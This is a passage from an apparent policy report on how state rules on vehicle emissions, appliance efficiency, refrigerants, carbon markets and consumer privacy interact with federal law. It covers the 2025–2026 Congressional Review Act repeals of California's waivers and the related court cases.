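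### How the Congressional Review Act avoids the 60-vote threshold

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act in 1996 to help it overturn new federal regulations. As Howell explains the procedure, it works as follows:

1. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send a report on it to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress.
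2. Congress generally has 60 days after receiving the report to act. A member introduces a joint resolution disapproving the rule.
3. If a Senate committee has not reported the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it to the floor.
4. The Senate may debate it for no more than ten hours, and senators may not amend or postpone it.
5. If both houses pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule ceases to have effect.
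6. The agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it.

The fourth step removes the 60-vote threshold. Senators can normally keep debate going until 60 of them vote to end it, but under the Act debate ends automatically and a simple majority can pass the resolution.

The Act lets 51 senators remove a rule, while a law authorizing the agency to try again needs 60 votes. This is a serious gap in the protection that the 60-vote threshold gives state law, but it matters only where a state needs federal permission that Congress can treat as a rule. Most state laws need no such permission, so the Act does not apply to them.

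In February 2025 EPA sent Congress three waivers, including the one for the 2035 requirement. The House approved resolutions against all three, and the Senate followed in May. The Senate passed the resolution on the 2035 requirement 51 to 44, nine votes short of the usual 60-vote threshold. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025.

### The dispute over whether a waiver is a rule

In federal administrative law, a rule sets general policy for the future, while an order settles a particular case, for example by granting a license. The Congressional Review Act covers only rules and excludes those "of particular applicability", meaning rules addressed to a specific party.

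EPA had treated waivers as orders for decades. When carmakers raised the question in 2009, the agency answered that a waiver applies existing law to one state's request and directly settles only that state's rights. The effects on carmakers and other states come from California's regulations and from section 177. Fuel industry groups accepted and relied on this position at the time. Howell records that by 2013 one of them was arguing the opposite and complaining that calling a waiver an order "blocks Congress from taking expedited action".

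GAO rejected the new theory in 2023 and again in March 2025. It found that a waiver is an order, not a rule, and that even if a waiver were a rule, it would fall under the exclusion because it concerns only California. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed that the Act did not apply. Several Republican senators were reluctant to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so John Thune, the majority leader, asked the Senate to decide that resolutions meeting the Act's procedural requirements qualified for the fast track, and it did.

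EPA's best argument is practical. In June 2026 the agency said that waivers have "prospective, national effects", because other states adopt the standards they authorize. This is true, and it is also why California's rules were so valuable to the rest of the country. But a decision about one state's request isn't a general rule just because it has national effects, and GAO has the better case on the text of the law. GAO's view did not save the three waivers, because the Senate decides for itself how to apply its own procedures.

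California and ten other states sued on the day the president signed the resolutions. In *California v. United States*, they argue that Congress violated the separation of powers and the rights of states, and that EPA acted unlawfully in sending the waivers. The federal district court in Northern California heard argument on the government's motion to dismiss on February 19, 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* reported that the court had not decided the case by early September.

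### A truck agreement that failed

The 2025 resolutions also tested a second set of voluntary agreements. In the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023, the major truck and engine makers had promised to meet California's truck standards whatever happened to the state's legal authority. In return, CARB relaxed some of its limits on nitrogen oxides to match federal ones and promised at least four years' notice of new requirements.

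Two of the three waivers that Congress repealed covered trucks. One had allowed California to require that zero-emission models make up 40% to 75% of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck. In August 2025 Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International sued to be released from both the standards and their partnership agreement with California, and the Justice Department joined the suit on their side. California then sued the four companies for breach of contract.

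The truck makers had promised to comply in just the circumstances that arose, but they still tried to leave. Under the car agreements, companies had agreed to do somewhat more of what they already planned, and electric cars had a growing market. Electric trucks cost far more than diesel ones and sold slowly, so the truck makers had much more to gain by leaving. The federal government, which was hostile to the deal, also gave them legal help. Voluntary agreements seem able to keep a standard in effect during a short gap in legal authority when companies can meet it cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for that authority.

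### Judge Howell's injunction of September 2026

On June 12, 2026, a year after the first repeals, EPA sent Congress four more waivers. Three were for the greenhouse gas and clean car rules that preceded the 2035 requirement, and the fourth was for lawn mowers, leaf blowers and other small engines. One waiver was 17 years old, but EPA could still send it because the 60-day period starts only when Congress receives a report, and nobody had sent a report on it. In July EPA added two waivers for ships and harbor craft.

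California sued in Washington, D.C., and on September 2 Howell granted a preliminary injunction. The decision in *California v. EPA* rests on a narrow point, the legal definition of a rule. The Congressional Review Act takes its definition from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, and narrows it. Something that is not a rule under the general law therefore can't be one under the Review Act. EPA had stated in each of the four waivers that it was not a rule. Howell reasoned that by submitting them as "final rules", EPA had either misled Congress or changed their legal classification. She took EPA at its word and concluded that it had changed the classification.

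This allowed her to avoid a clause in the Review Act that bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter". She held that the clause protects the sending of a report, but not the earlier decision to turn an order into a rule, which falls under the general law. In her view, reclassification also harmed California. A license holder normally has a right to be told of a problem and given a chance to correct it before an agency starts to revoke the license, but this protection does not apply to rules.

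Howell's *Order* (2026) required EPA to restore the situation before June 12, correct its public statements and stop giving effect to the reclassification of these and other waivers. The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026).

The injunction does not bind Congress. Howell agreed with EPA that courts can't review how Congress handles a report. She also refused to let California base its case on the risk that Congress would repeal the waivers, because a judge may not stop legislators from voting. The ruling was preliminary and left the validity of the 2025 resolutions to the court in California.

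This limit soon mattered for the ship and harbor craft waivers. On September 11, Howell ruled that EPA had also acted improperly in sending those waivers to Congress, Shepardson reported. The House still voted 216 to 211 to repeal the ship waiver. On December 3, the Senate approved both repeals, 51 to 46 on ships and 50 to 39 on harbor craft, and sent them to the president, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules* (2026).

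The ship rule requires vessels in port to plug into electric power or capture their exhaust. Some of its effects will probably survive repeal. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have spent more than $400 million on shore power, and the head of the Los Angeles port expects ships to keep using it, according to *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (Stone, 2026).

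At the start of December 2026, the nine waivers that EPA had sent to Congress stood as follows:

| Waiver, with year of publication | What it allows California to require | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Trucks (2023) | A rising share of zero-emission trucks | Congress repealed it in June 2025; California is suing |
| Advanced Clean Cars II (2025) | Only zero-emission new cars by 2035 | Same |
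| Truck engine limits (2025) | Lower nitrogen oxide emissions | Same |
| First greenhouse gas limits (2009) | Limits on 2009 and later cars | Injunction against EPA, which has appealed |
| Advanced Clean Cars (2013) | Greenhouse gas, smog and zero-emission rules | Same |
| Restoration of Advanced Clean Cars (2022) | The parts that EPA withdrew in 2019 | Same |
| Small off-road engines (2025) | Limits on mowers, leaf blowers and generators | Same |
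| Ships at berth (2023) | Shore power or exhaust capture | Both houses voted to repeal it; awaiting the president |
| Harbor craft (2025) | Cleaner engines on tugboats and ferries | Same |

### The fuel economy suit and the end of the federal limits

The Justice Department brought another challenge on March 12, 2026, when it sued CARB under the 1975 fuel economy law. That law preempts state rules "related to" fuel economy standards while a federal standard is in effect. The department argues that carbon dioxide limits and fuel economy standards are "two sides of the same coin", since regulators calculate a car's mileage from the carbon in its exhaust. It makes a similar argument about requirements to sell electric cars, because those sales raise a manufacturer's average mileage. It also argues that a Clean Air Act waiver is no defense, because the fuel economy law has no waiver provision.

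The physical premise is correct, as the conversion from grams to miles per gallon shows. The legal conclusion is open to doubt, because the two judges who considered it in 2007 rejected it, and the Supreme Court said that year that the duties of EPA and the Department of Transportation could overlap. But the carmakers dropped their cases as part of the 2009 agreement that made California's rule national, before any appeals court had ruled on this question, the rule's weakest legal point.

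This suit is probably the most dangerous challenge to California's climate rules. If the department wins, a future EPA could not restore the rules by granting a new waiver, and Congress would have to change the fuel economy law. California's limits on smog-forming pollution would be much safer, since carmakers can meet most of them without changing how much fuel a car burns.

EPA has already repealed the federal half of the national program. Its greenhouse gas limits for cars were based on its formal finding in 2009 that these gases endanger public health and welfare. EPA repealed both the finding and the limits on February 12, 2026, effective April 20, according to *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* (Jones, 2026). Federal limits on other pollutants from cars remain.

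About 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, are challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July most of them asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA would have to redo part of its analysis, according to a blogger's critical account, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). They objected that EPA had justified its claim that car limits would be "futile" with new data and methods that the public had no chance to examine. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to a post with the same title on Watts Up With That? (2026), a blog that opposes climate regulation.

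Federal greenhouse gas limits applied to new cars from the 2012 model year until 2026. Repeal can't undo the fuel savings from cars sold in those years, so California's 2002 law had a large effect even though the national standard it helped to create did not last. But California is in one respect worse off than if the federal government had never acted on car pollution, because section 209(a) bars state limits for new cars and, as worded, applies whether or not a federal limit exists. If California loses its remaining waivers and the repeal of the 2009 finding survives in court, new cars will face no greenhouse gas limit from either government, and only the federal mileage standards will restrain their carbon dioxide emissions.

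## Climate policy beyond cars: appliances, refrigerants and carbon markets

State efficiency standards for appliances led to a national law in 1987 that is still in force, and state bans on certain refrigerants preceded a national phase-down in 2020. State carbon markets never became national, but they continued after the federal bill that would have suspended them failed.

### Appliance standards before 1987

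California enacted the country's first appliance efficiency standards in 1974, according to the Department of Energy's *History and Impacts*. These standards either cap a product's energy use or set a minimum efficiency. Buyers tend to notice a refrigerator's price more than its running cost, and landlords and builders choose many appliances that someone else will pay to run.

In 1975 Congress created a federal program of labels, test procedures and energy targets for appliances. Three years later it told the Department of Energy to set binding standards, which would preempt state ones. *Appliance & Equipment Efficiency Standards*, a history from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a research group that favors such standards, describes preemption as a concession to manufacturers. Manufacturers also won a requirement that the department consider how each standard would affect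 them. Many in the industry expected that requirement to stop the department from ever issuing a standard.

The Carter administration proposed efficiency standards for appliances in 1980 but left office before completing them. The Reagan administration then adopted a new definition of the "significant" energy savings needed to justify a standard, found that the likely savings fell short, and decided to set no standards. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and a federal appeals court rejected the Energy Department's approach in 1985.

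Meanwhile more states were considering standards of their own. By 1986 appliance manufacturers had concluded that uniform federal standards were better than a variety of state ones, according to the department's *History of Federal Appliance Standards*. Carmakers had reached the same conclusion 20 years earlier for the same reason. The 1985 ruling probably helped persuade appliance manufacturers too, since it made federal standards likely whether or not they cooperated.

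In 1986, manufacturers and supporters of efficiency agreed to back national standards for a range of products (ACEEE, *Appliance Equipment Efficiency Standards*). Congress passed the resulting bill, but President Reagan let it die late that year by not signing it after Congress had adjourned. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts and 63 colleagues reintroduced it in early 1987. This time the White House had "no objection" (Reagan 1987, *Statement of Administration Policy*). Both houses passed the bill by overwhelming margins, and Reagan signed it on March 17, 1987 (*Appliance standards pass*).

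States had made the lack of federal standards expensive for manufacturers, who came to want a law requiring them. The administration had refused to set standards, but it had few allies left in opposing the law and accepted it.

### National standards in exchange for preemption

The *National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987* gave manufacturers broad preemption. Once a federal standard covers a product, states generally may not set their own efficiency rules for it.

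A state can ask the Department of Energy for a waiver, but it must prove that it has "unusual and compelling" energy or water interests that differ substantially from national ones. The department must still refuse if the state's rule would significantly burden manufacturing or sales nationwide. Unlike the waiver for cars, this one puts the burden of proof on the state, and other states cannot copy the result because there is no equivalent of section 177. In 2006 the department refused to let California limit the water that washing machines use, and in 2009 an appeals court found its reasoning inadequate.

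Alexandra Klass, a law professor, has criticized this arrangement in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. States and cities have led the country in writing energy codes for buildings, but they have very little power over the efficiency of the appliances inside them. The federal appliance law also preempts some rules that don't mention efficiency. Berkeley, California, banned gas pipes in most new buildings in 2019, and a federal appeals court held in 2023 that the law preempted the ban because the ban kept people from using gas appliances that federal standards covered.

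In return, supporters of efficiency got standards written into the statute, so an unsympathetic administration could not decline to issue them, and deadlines for the department to consider stricter ones. Congress also added an unusual safeguard for refrigerators. If the department missed its deadline for a new standard, limits that California had adopted in 1984 would apply in that state without federal preemption. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to want the department to finish on time, which it did.

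The other main protection was the anti-backsliding rule. The department may tighten a standard, but it may not raise the maximum energy use or lower the minimum efficiency. Federal standards limit how strict state standards can be, so without this rule the states would have given up their power in exchange for standards that any later administration could weaken.

### How much energy the standards saved

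Refrigerators are the usual example. By manufacturers' test figures, the average new model used roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours a year in 1972, 970 in 1987, 660 in 1993 and about 500 after a stricter federal standard took effect in 2001. Annual use fell by about 1,200 kilowatt-hours, which saves $180 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, even though the typical refrigerator became larger.

About 730 of those 1,200 kilowatt-hours had been cut by 1987, before the first federal limits for refrigerators took effect in 1990. California's standards contributed to this earlier decline, as did high electricity prices and better insulation and compressors. The effect of federal standards is clearest in the early 1990s, when average use fell by more than a quarter in three years as the 1993 standard came into force.

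The Department of Energy estimated that the standards in place by 2016 for all products would save nearly 142 quadrillion British thermal units of energy by 2030, more than the United States uses in a year, and $2 trillion in utility bills. These figures, reported in the Alliance to Save Energy's *Energy Efficiency Appliance and Equipment Standards*, are projections that depend on how much manufacturers would have improved their products anyway. But even half these savings would far exceed anything California could have achieved within its own borders.

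### The bar on weakening in 2025 and 2026

The bar on weakening standards faced its first serious test in 2004. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration had required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient than the existing minimum. The Bush administration tried to reduce the required improvement to 20% before the rule took effect. A federal appeals court held that the bar already protected the stricter standard, which then came into force.

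In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to weaken or withdraw many appliance standards. It argued that the law's history allowed this and that a standard can make economic sense when issued but not later. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a blog post by environmental law scholars, replied that the statute treats an "amended standard" as a stricter one and offers no way to petition for a weaker one. The post reads the text better than the department does. Its policy argument is also persuasive, since companies have more reason to invest in efficient designs if they know a standard will last.

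Congress moved faster by using the Congressional Review Act. The department had postponed seven Biden-era efficiency rules in February 2025, and on May 9 President Trump signed resolutions repealing four of them (Solano, 2026, *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good*). The four included standards for tankless gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators. The bar on weakening standards applies to the department but not to Congress, which needed only a simple majority to use the Act. The repeals left older, weaker federal standards in place, and these still preempt state law, so California could not restore the lost standards within its borders.

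A third way to weaken a standard is through the courts. In November 2025 an appeals court upheld Biden-era standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters, which opponents said would ban the sale of various gas appliances. On June 8, 2026, the Supreme Court set that decision aside (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*, 2026). It told the appeals court to reconsider because the federal government had changed its position, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The order did not decide whether the standards were lawful. But an administration could stop defending a standard and a court could then strike it down, which would weaken regulation without the department amending anything.

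In July 2026 the Department of Energy also proposed new procedures for setting standards, to "permanently end" mandates that it said raise costs (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). Stricter procedures could stop new standards without changing existing ones, so the bar on weakening standards does not prevent this.

The bar has therefore slowed the current rollback but not prevented it. Congress has removed only a few recent standards, and most of the tightening since 1987 remains in force. These standards have survived better than the federal greenhouse gas limits for cars, which EPA could repeal by itself because no comparable rule protected them.

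### State refrigerant bans and the 2020 phase-down

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and air conditioners after an international treaty phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

EPA banned HFCs from a range of products in 2015, using its authority over substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), a federal appeals court held that this authority did not let the agency make companies replace HFCs if they had already switched to them. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the opinion.

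California put many of the lost federal bans into state law in 2018. Washington and Vermont passed bans in 2019, and several more states followed. The states mostly copied EPA's list, so manufacturers could usually comply with the same products, but deadlines differed and states could go further. *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill*, an article in the trade publication ACHR News, described this patchwork as a looming "logistical and planning disaster" for makers of heating and cooling equipment.

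The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, a bill to phase down HFCs nationally, attracted sponsors from both parties. Most industry witnesses at a 2020 Senate hearing supported it, as did states and environmental groups, according to NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing*. Companies had reasons besides state laws to support it. Most countries had agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, and global markets were already moving away from the chemicals, according to *The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2021), an overview from AHRI, the equipment makers' trade group. American chemical companies had also developed replacements that they wanted to sell.

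The main dispute was over preemption. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican chair of the Senate environment committee, feared that manufacturers would have to build different equipment for different states. The White House backed preemption strongly enough to raise the possibility of a veto, according to ACHR News' *HFC Phasedown Concerns Center on Exemptions, Preemption, Timeframes*. Supporters of the bill answered that once a company had stopped using HFCs, "there is nothing left for the state to regulate".

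Bloomberg Law's *Senators Reach Agreement on Issue That Stalled Energy Bill* (2020) reports that Barrasso reached an agreement in September 2020 with the bill's lead sponsors, Democrat Tom Carper and Republican John Kennedy. The changes mostly addressed the concerns of smaller HFC users and left the core of the bill alone, according to AHRI's *Summary Barrasso Kennedy Carper Amendment* (2020). The final law kept only a narrow preemption clause, which bars new state rules for at least five years on certain uses for which replacements are scarce, according to Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus*. The clause does not cover heating and air conditioning, and a contractors' association said it was disappointed.

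The Act became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a large spending bill. It requires an 85% cut in the production and consumption of HFCs from their baseline by 2036, with interim limits of 60% of the baseline from 2024 and 30% from 2029. It also lets EPA restrict the use of HFCs in particular industries.

This law served the states better than the 1987 appliance law had. It went further than their own bans by limiting the total supply of the chemicals as well as their use in listed products, and it left states most of their power to set stricter rules. California, Washington and New York have since applied some. Industry accepted a federal minimum largely because it expected the phase-down to make state rules less important over time, and because the law solved problems unrelated to the states, such as access to foreign markets.

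The phase-down has so far lasted better than federal climate rules that rest on EPA's general powers. In autumn 2025 EPA proposed to relax deadlines for removing HFCs from some kinds of equipment. The Act leaves those deadlines largely to EPA's judgment, but the 85% target and the steps toward it are written into the statute, so only Congress can change them.

### Carbon markets in the Northeast and California

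A carbon market, or cap-and-trade program, limits total emissions from a group of companies. The government issues one allowance for each ton under the limit, and every company must hand in an allowance for each ton it emits. Suppose one plant can cut emissions for $10 a ton and another for $50 a ton. If allowances cost $30, the first plant cuts its emissions and sells its spare allowances to the second, so total emissions stay within the limit at a lower cost than if both plants had to make the same cuts.

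Ten northeastern and mid-Atlantic states started the first mandatory American carbon market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), in 2009. It covers carbon dioxide from larger power plants. California passed a law in 2006 to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and opened its own market in 2013. That market has included transport fuels since 2015 and now covers roughly three-quarters of the state's emissions.

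State carbon markets can't spread the way car and appliance standards did, because they mostly apply to power plants and factories in the participating states, not to products. A power company gains nothing by buying allowances for a plant in Ohio, which doesn't participate. For these markets to become national, other states would have to join or Congress would have to act.

Congress came close to creating a national carbon market in 2009. On June 26 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill sponsored by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, who had also sponsored the appliance law. The bill would have cut emissions from covered sources to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programs from 2012 through 2017 and let holders of state allowances exchange them for federal ones.

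On paper this was a good trade for the participating states, because they would have exchanged a program covering their own plants for one covering most of the country's emissions, including those of coal states that did not intend to act. But RGGI would have had to stop after three years, and California's market could not have opened before 2018. If a later Congress had repealed the federal program, the states would have had to rebuild theirs from scratch.

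The Senate never voted on the bill. Its Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 because they could not find 60 votes, and the state markets survived because no national market replaced them. The state markets had given Congress a working model, but they had put little pressure on companies in other states to ask for a federal law. Appliance makers in 1986 had faced state rules on products they sold nationwide, whereas most power companies in 2009 operated in states with no carbon price.

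### What the state carbon markets achieved

Carbon dioxide from power plants in the RGGI states has fallen by about half since 2005, but over the same period cheap natural gas also displaced coal and the 2008 recession reduced demand for electricity. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015), in *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?*, tried to separate these causes statistically and estimated that emissions would have been 24% higher without the program. That is a large effect for an allowance price of only a few dollars a ton, and part of it may reflect the energy-saving programs that states funded by selling allowances.

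Some of the emissions moved outside the RGGI region. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (2018) that coal plants inside the region produced less power while gas plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio produced more. Total emissions still fell, because gas is cleaner than coal, but by less than in the RGGI states alone.

California's emissions fell below their 1990 level in 2016, four years ahead of schedule, but its carbon market was only one of many causes. The state also required utilities to buy renewable power and had strict car standards. For years allowances traded close to the minimum price, which suggests that the limit on emissions was not very demanding. *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng, 2023) nevertheless found that emissions from regulated industrial plants fell by several percent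 a year relative to similar unregulated ones. The evidence supports a real but moderate effect in both programs.

Membership in RGGI has depended heavily on who governs each state. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021 and left after 2023. Pennsylvania adopted rules to join, fought over them in court for years and abandoned them in a 2025 budget deal. One election can be enough to end a state's participation, because state programs lack the protection that the Senate's 60-vote threshold gives federal laws.

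Support on the West Coast has been steadier. Washington opened a carbon market in 2023, and its voters rejected a proposal to repeal it the next year. In September 2025, California extended its market to 2045 and renamed it Cap-and-Invest. According to *State Climate Policies Test Federal Rollbacks* (Jones, 2026), Oregon has its own legally enforceable limits.

The state carbon markets matter more now that federal limits are disappearing. Jones reports that EPA repealed most greenhouse gas standards for coal and gas power plants in September 2026, and that 21 states sued on October 1. If the repeal survives, state programs will be the main legal limit on carbon dioxide from American power plants, though most states will have no such program.

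### The 2025 order and the federal lawsuits

On April 8, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to identify state laws that burden domestic energy and stop enforcement of any that the attorney general judged illegal. The order, *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach* (Federal Register, 2025), gives priority to laws on climate change, greenhouse gas emissions and carbon taxes. It criticizes New York and Vermont for charging energy companies for past emissions, and California for "impossible caps" on carbon. A lawyer at an environmental group told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the order was "kind of like a laundry list" of what the oil and gas industry dislikes.

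An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the climate order depends on lawsuits, as does the comparable order on state AI laws. Legal Planet's *The Mirage of Trump's State Climate Law Executive Order* (2025) argued that the state programs the order targets involve "little to no legal or constitutional overreach". The first Trump administration had already sued over the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's, arguing that it intruded on foreign policy, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020.

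The Justice Department first sued Michigan and Hawaii to stop them from suing oil companies, and New York and Vermont over their laws on past emissions. Judges dismissed the Michigan case in January 2026 and the Hawaii case in April. The department had sued Hawaii before the state filed its own lawsuit, and the judge found that the alleged harm to national energy supplies depended on "multiple layers of unpredictable future events", according to Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration's Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit*. By then the department had filed seven suits against state and local climate action, and it sued Minnesota in May (Clark 2026, *The Trump admin is trying to stop state climate lawsuits*). The dismissals were limited victories for the states. The Michigan ruling was procedural and left open whether federal law preempts state climate claims, according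 to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Michigan Federal Court Rejects Trump Administration Efforts to Quash Michigan State Action*.

New York lost on that question. Its Climate Change Superfund Act, signed in December 2024, sought $75 billion from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions since 2000, to pay for protection against floods, heat and other damage. West Virginia led 22 states in a challenge, and business groups brought another. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes held that the Clean Air Act preempted the law because charging companies for emissions in effect regulates those emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that rejected a similar claim by New York City. She also held separately that the law's demands on foreign producers would interfere with foreign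 affairs (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* (2026) describes the ruling as the first to strike down a state climate superfund law. On September 23, Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result in the Justice Department's own case and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law (Jones, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, 2026).

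These rulings probably don't endanger the carbon markets. New York tried to charge companies for decades of past emissions worldwide, while RGGI and California charge mainly for current emissions from sources inside their borders, which states have long had the power to regulate.

### The Boulder case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon decide how far states can go in seeking damages for climate change. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over local harm from climate change, and Colorado's highest court let the case proceed. The Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

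The companies argue that the Constitution's structure prevents one state from imposing liability for emissions elsewhere, and that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims in any case. Boulder replies that its suit concerns deception by fuel producers and does not regulate emissions. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Justice Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it. But Justice Kavanaugh pointed to a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution that crosses their borders.

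The administration supports the companies, but its other policies may have weakened their position. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal common-law claims against power companies because Congress had given EPA authority to regulate their carbon dioxide emissions. EPA has since disclaimed much of that authority by repealing its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. States can now argue that federal law no longer covers the subject, although the justices spent little time on this point.

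The Court could also avoid the main question. Boulder's case has not reached trial, and justices including Thomas and Jackson asked whether the Court has jurisdiction before the state courts have finished. Justice Alito, who owns oil company stock, did not take part, which left eight justices to hear the argument. A 4–4 tie would let Boulder's suit continue without settling the law for any other state.

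## Consumer privacy: California's law and the federal bills

California passed the country's first data breach law in 2002 and its first comprehensive privacy law in 2018. Every other state has copied the breach law, and 22 have followed the privacy law with their own, most of them friendlier to business. Neither law has led to a national standard. Since 2022, Congress has considered three major bills that would have replaced much of state privacy law with federal rules, but has passed none.

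### Breach notification

California passed the first breach notification law, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), the state's privacy regulator. Such a law makes a company tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal information.

The law became famous in 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker, disclosed that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. ChoicePoint first notified only the about 35,000 who lived in California, where the law required it. After officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, the company notified everyone. Other states soon began passing breach laws, and Alabama became the last to do so in 2018.

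Sending more letters would have cost ChoicePoint very little, so by the reasoning of the heater example it should have notified everyone from the start. But each letter publicized the company's failure, which gave it a reason to keep the notice local. Public pressure and other legislatures spread the rule nationwide.

Congress has set data breach rules for particular industries, such as health care, but has passed no general breach law. Companies can comply with the differing state laws fairly easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) notes that Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people and Delaware gives them 60. A company that notifies everyone within 30 days meets both deadlines. Companies therefore had much less reason than carmakers and appliance makers had to ask Congress for a uniform rule.

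### The ballot measure behind the 2018 law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a ballot measure. Its sponsor, Alastair Mactaggart, backed the campaign with a real estate fortune, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* by Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce. Mactaggart gathered enough signatures to put the measure on the November 2018 ballot, then offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28. Legislators passed the CCPA unanimously that day, after about a week of debate.

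Technology companies disliked the bill but had reasons to prefer it to the ballot measure. California's legislature can amend its own statutes freely, but it can amend a law that voters have enacted only if that law allows it. The bill also let people sue only over data breaches, while the ballot measure would have let them sue over other violations too.

The CCPA took effect in 2020. It lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them, get a copy, demand that the business delete it, and forbid the business to sell it. A business needs consent before it sells the data of anyone aged 13 to 15. The law now covers companies that have more than $25 million in annual revenue, trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

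Most of these protections work only if a consumer uses them. The 2018 law put few limits on what a company could collect, and this became the main criticism of it.

Business groups began asking the legislature for amendments soon after the CCPA passed, and Mactaggart went back to the voters. More than 9.3 million Californians voted for his second measure, Proposition 24, in November 2020. It added rights to correct personal information, restrict the use of sensitive data, and stop companies from sharing data for targeted advertising. It also created the Privacy Protection Agency, which can write rules, audit companies, and fine them.

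Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with the measure's purpose and further it. A court could therefore strike down an amendment that weakened privacy. Like the bar on weakening appliance standards, however, this restriction doesn't bind Congress.

### Whether companies extended the rights nationwide

The evidence that the CCPA became a de facto national standard is thin. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to all its American customers. But it had already offered similar rights worldwide after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, so the extra cost was small.

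The heater example suggests that companies would extend the right to get a copy of one's data beyond California, but not the right to forbid its sale. Few people ask for a copy of their data, so answering requests from every state costs little. A company can lose advertising revenue each time someone forbids the sale of their data, and it can cheaply limit that right to Californians because a website can usually estimate where a visitor is.

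Among state privacy rules, those on opt-out signals have come closest to spreading nationwide without a federal law. California and 11 other states require businesses to honor these signals, which are browser settings that send every website a person visits an instruction not to sell that person's data. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Congress that browsers and websites had built the technology because of these laws (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). A person in Ohio can therefore send the signal, but no Ohio law requires websites to honor it.

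California's newest tool shows how easily a privacy right can remain limited to one state's residents. In January 2026 the state opened a website where residents can tell all registered data brokers at once to delete their information. More than 280,000 Californians had used it by late April. The brokers receive a list of people who live in California, so they can comply without changing how they treat anyone else.

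### Virginia's law and the states that copied it

Other states began passing comprehensive privacy laws in 2021, and most of them copied Virginia's. Fitzgerald traces the Virginia law to a 2019 Washington state bill that large technology companies helped draft. That bill failed, but an industry lobbyist urged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar one. EPIC opposes these laws and gave Virginia's an F in a scorecard it published with another advocacy group.

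Virginia's law gives consumers nearly the same rights as California's but is much weaker on enforcement. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem. No agency can write rules to keep the law up to date. The Congressional Research Service found that most states that passed privacy laws later also left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

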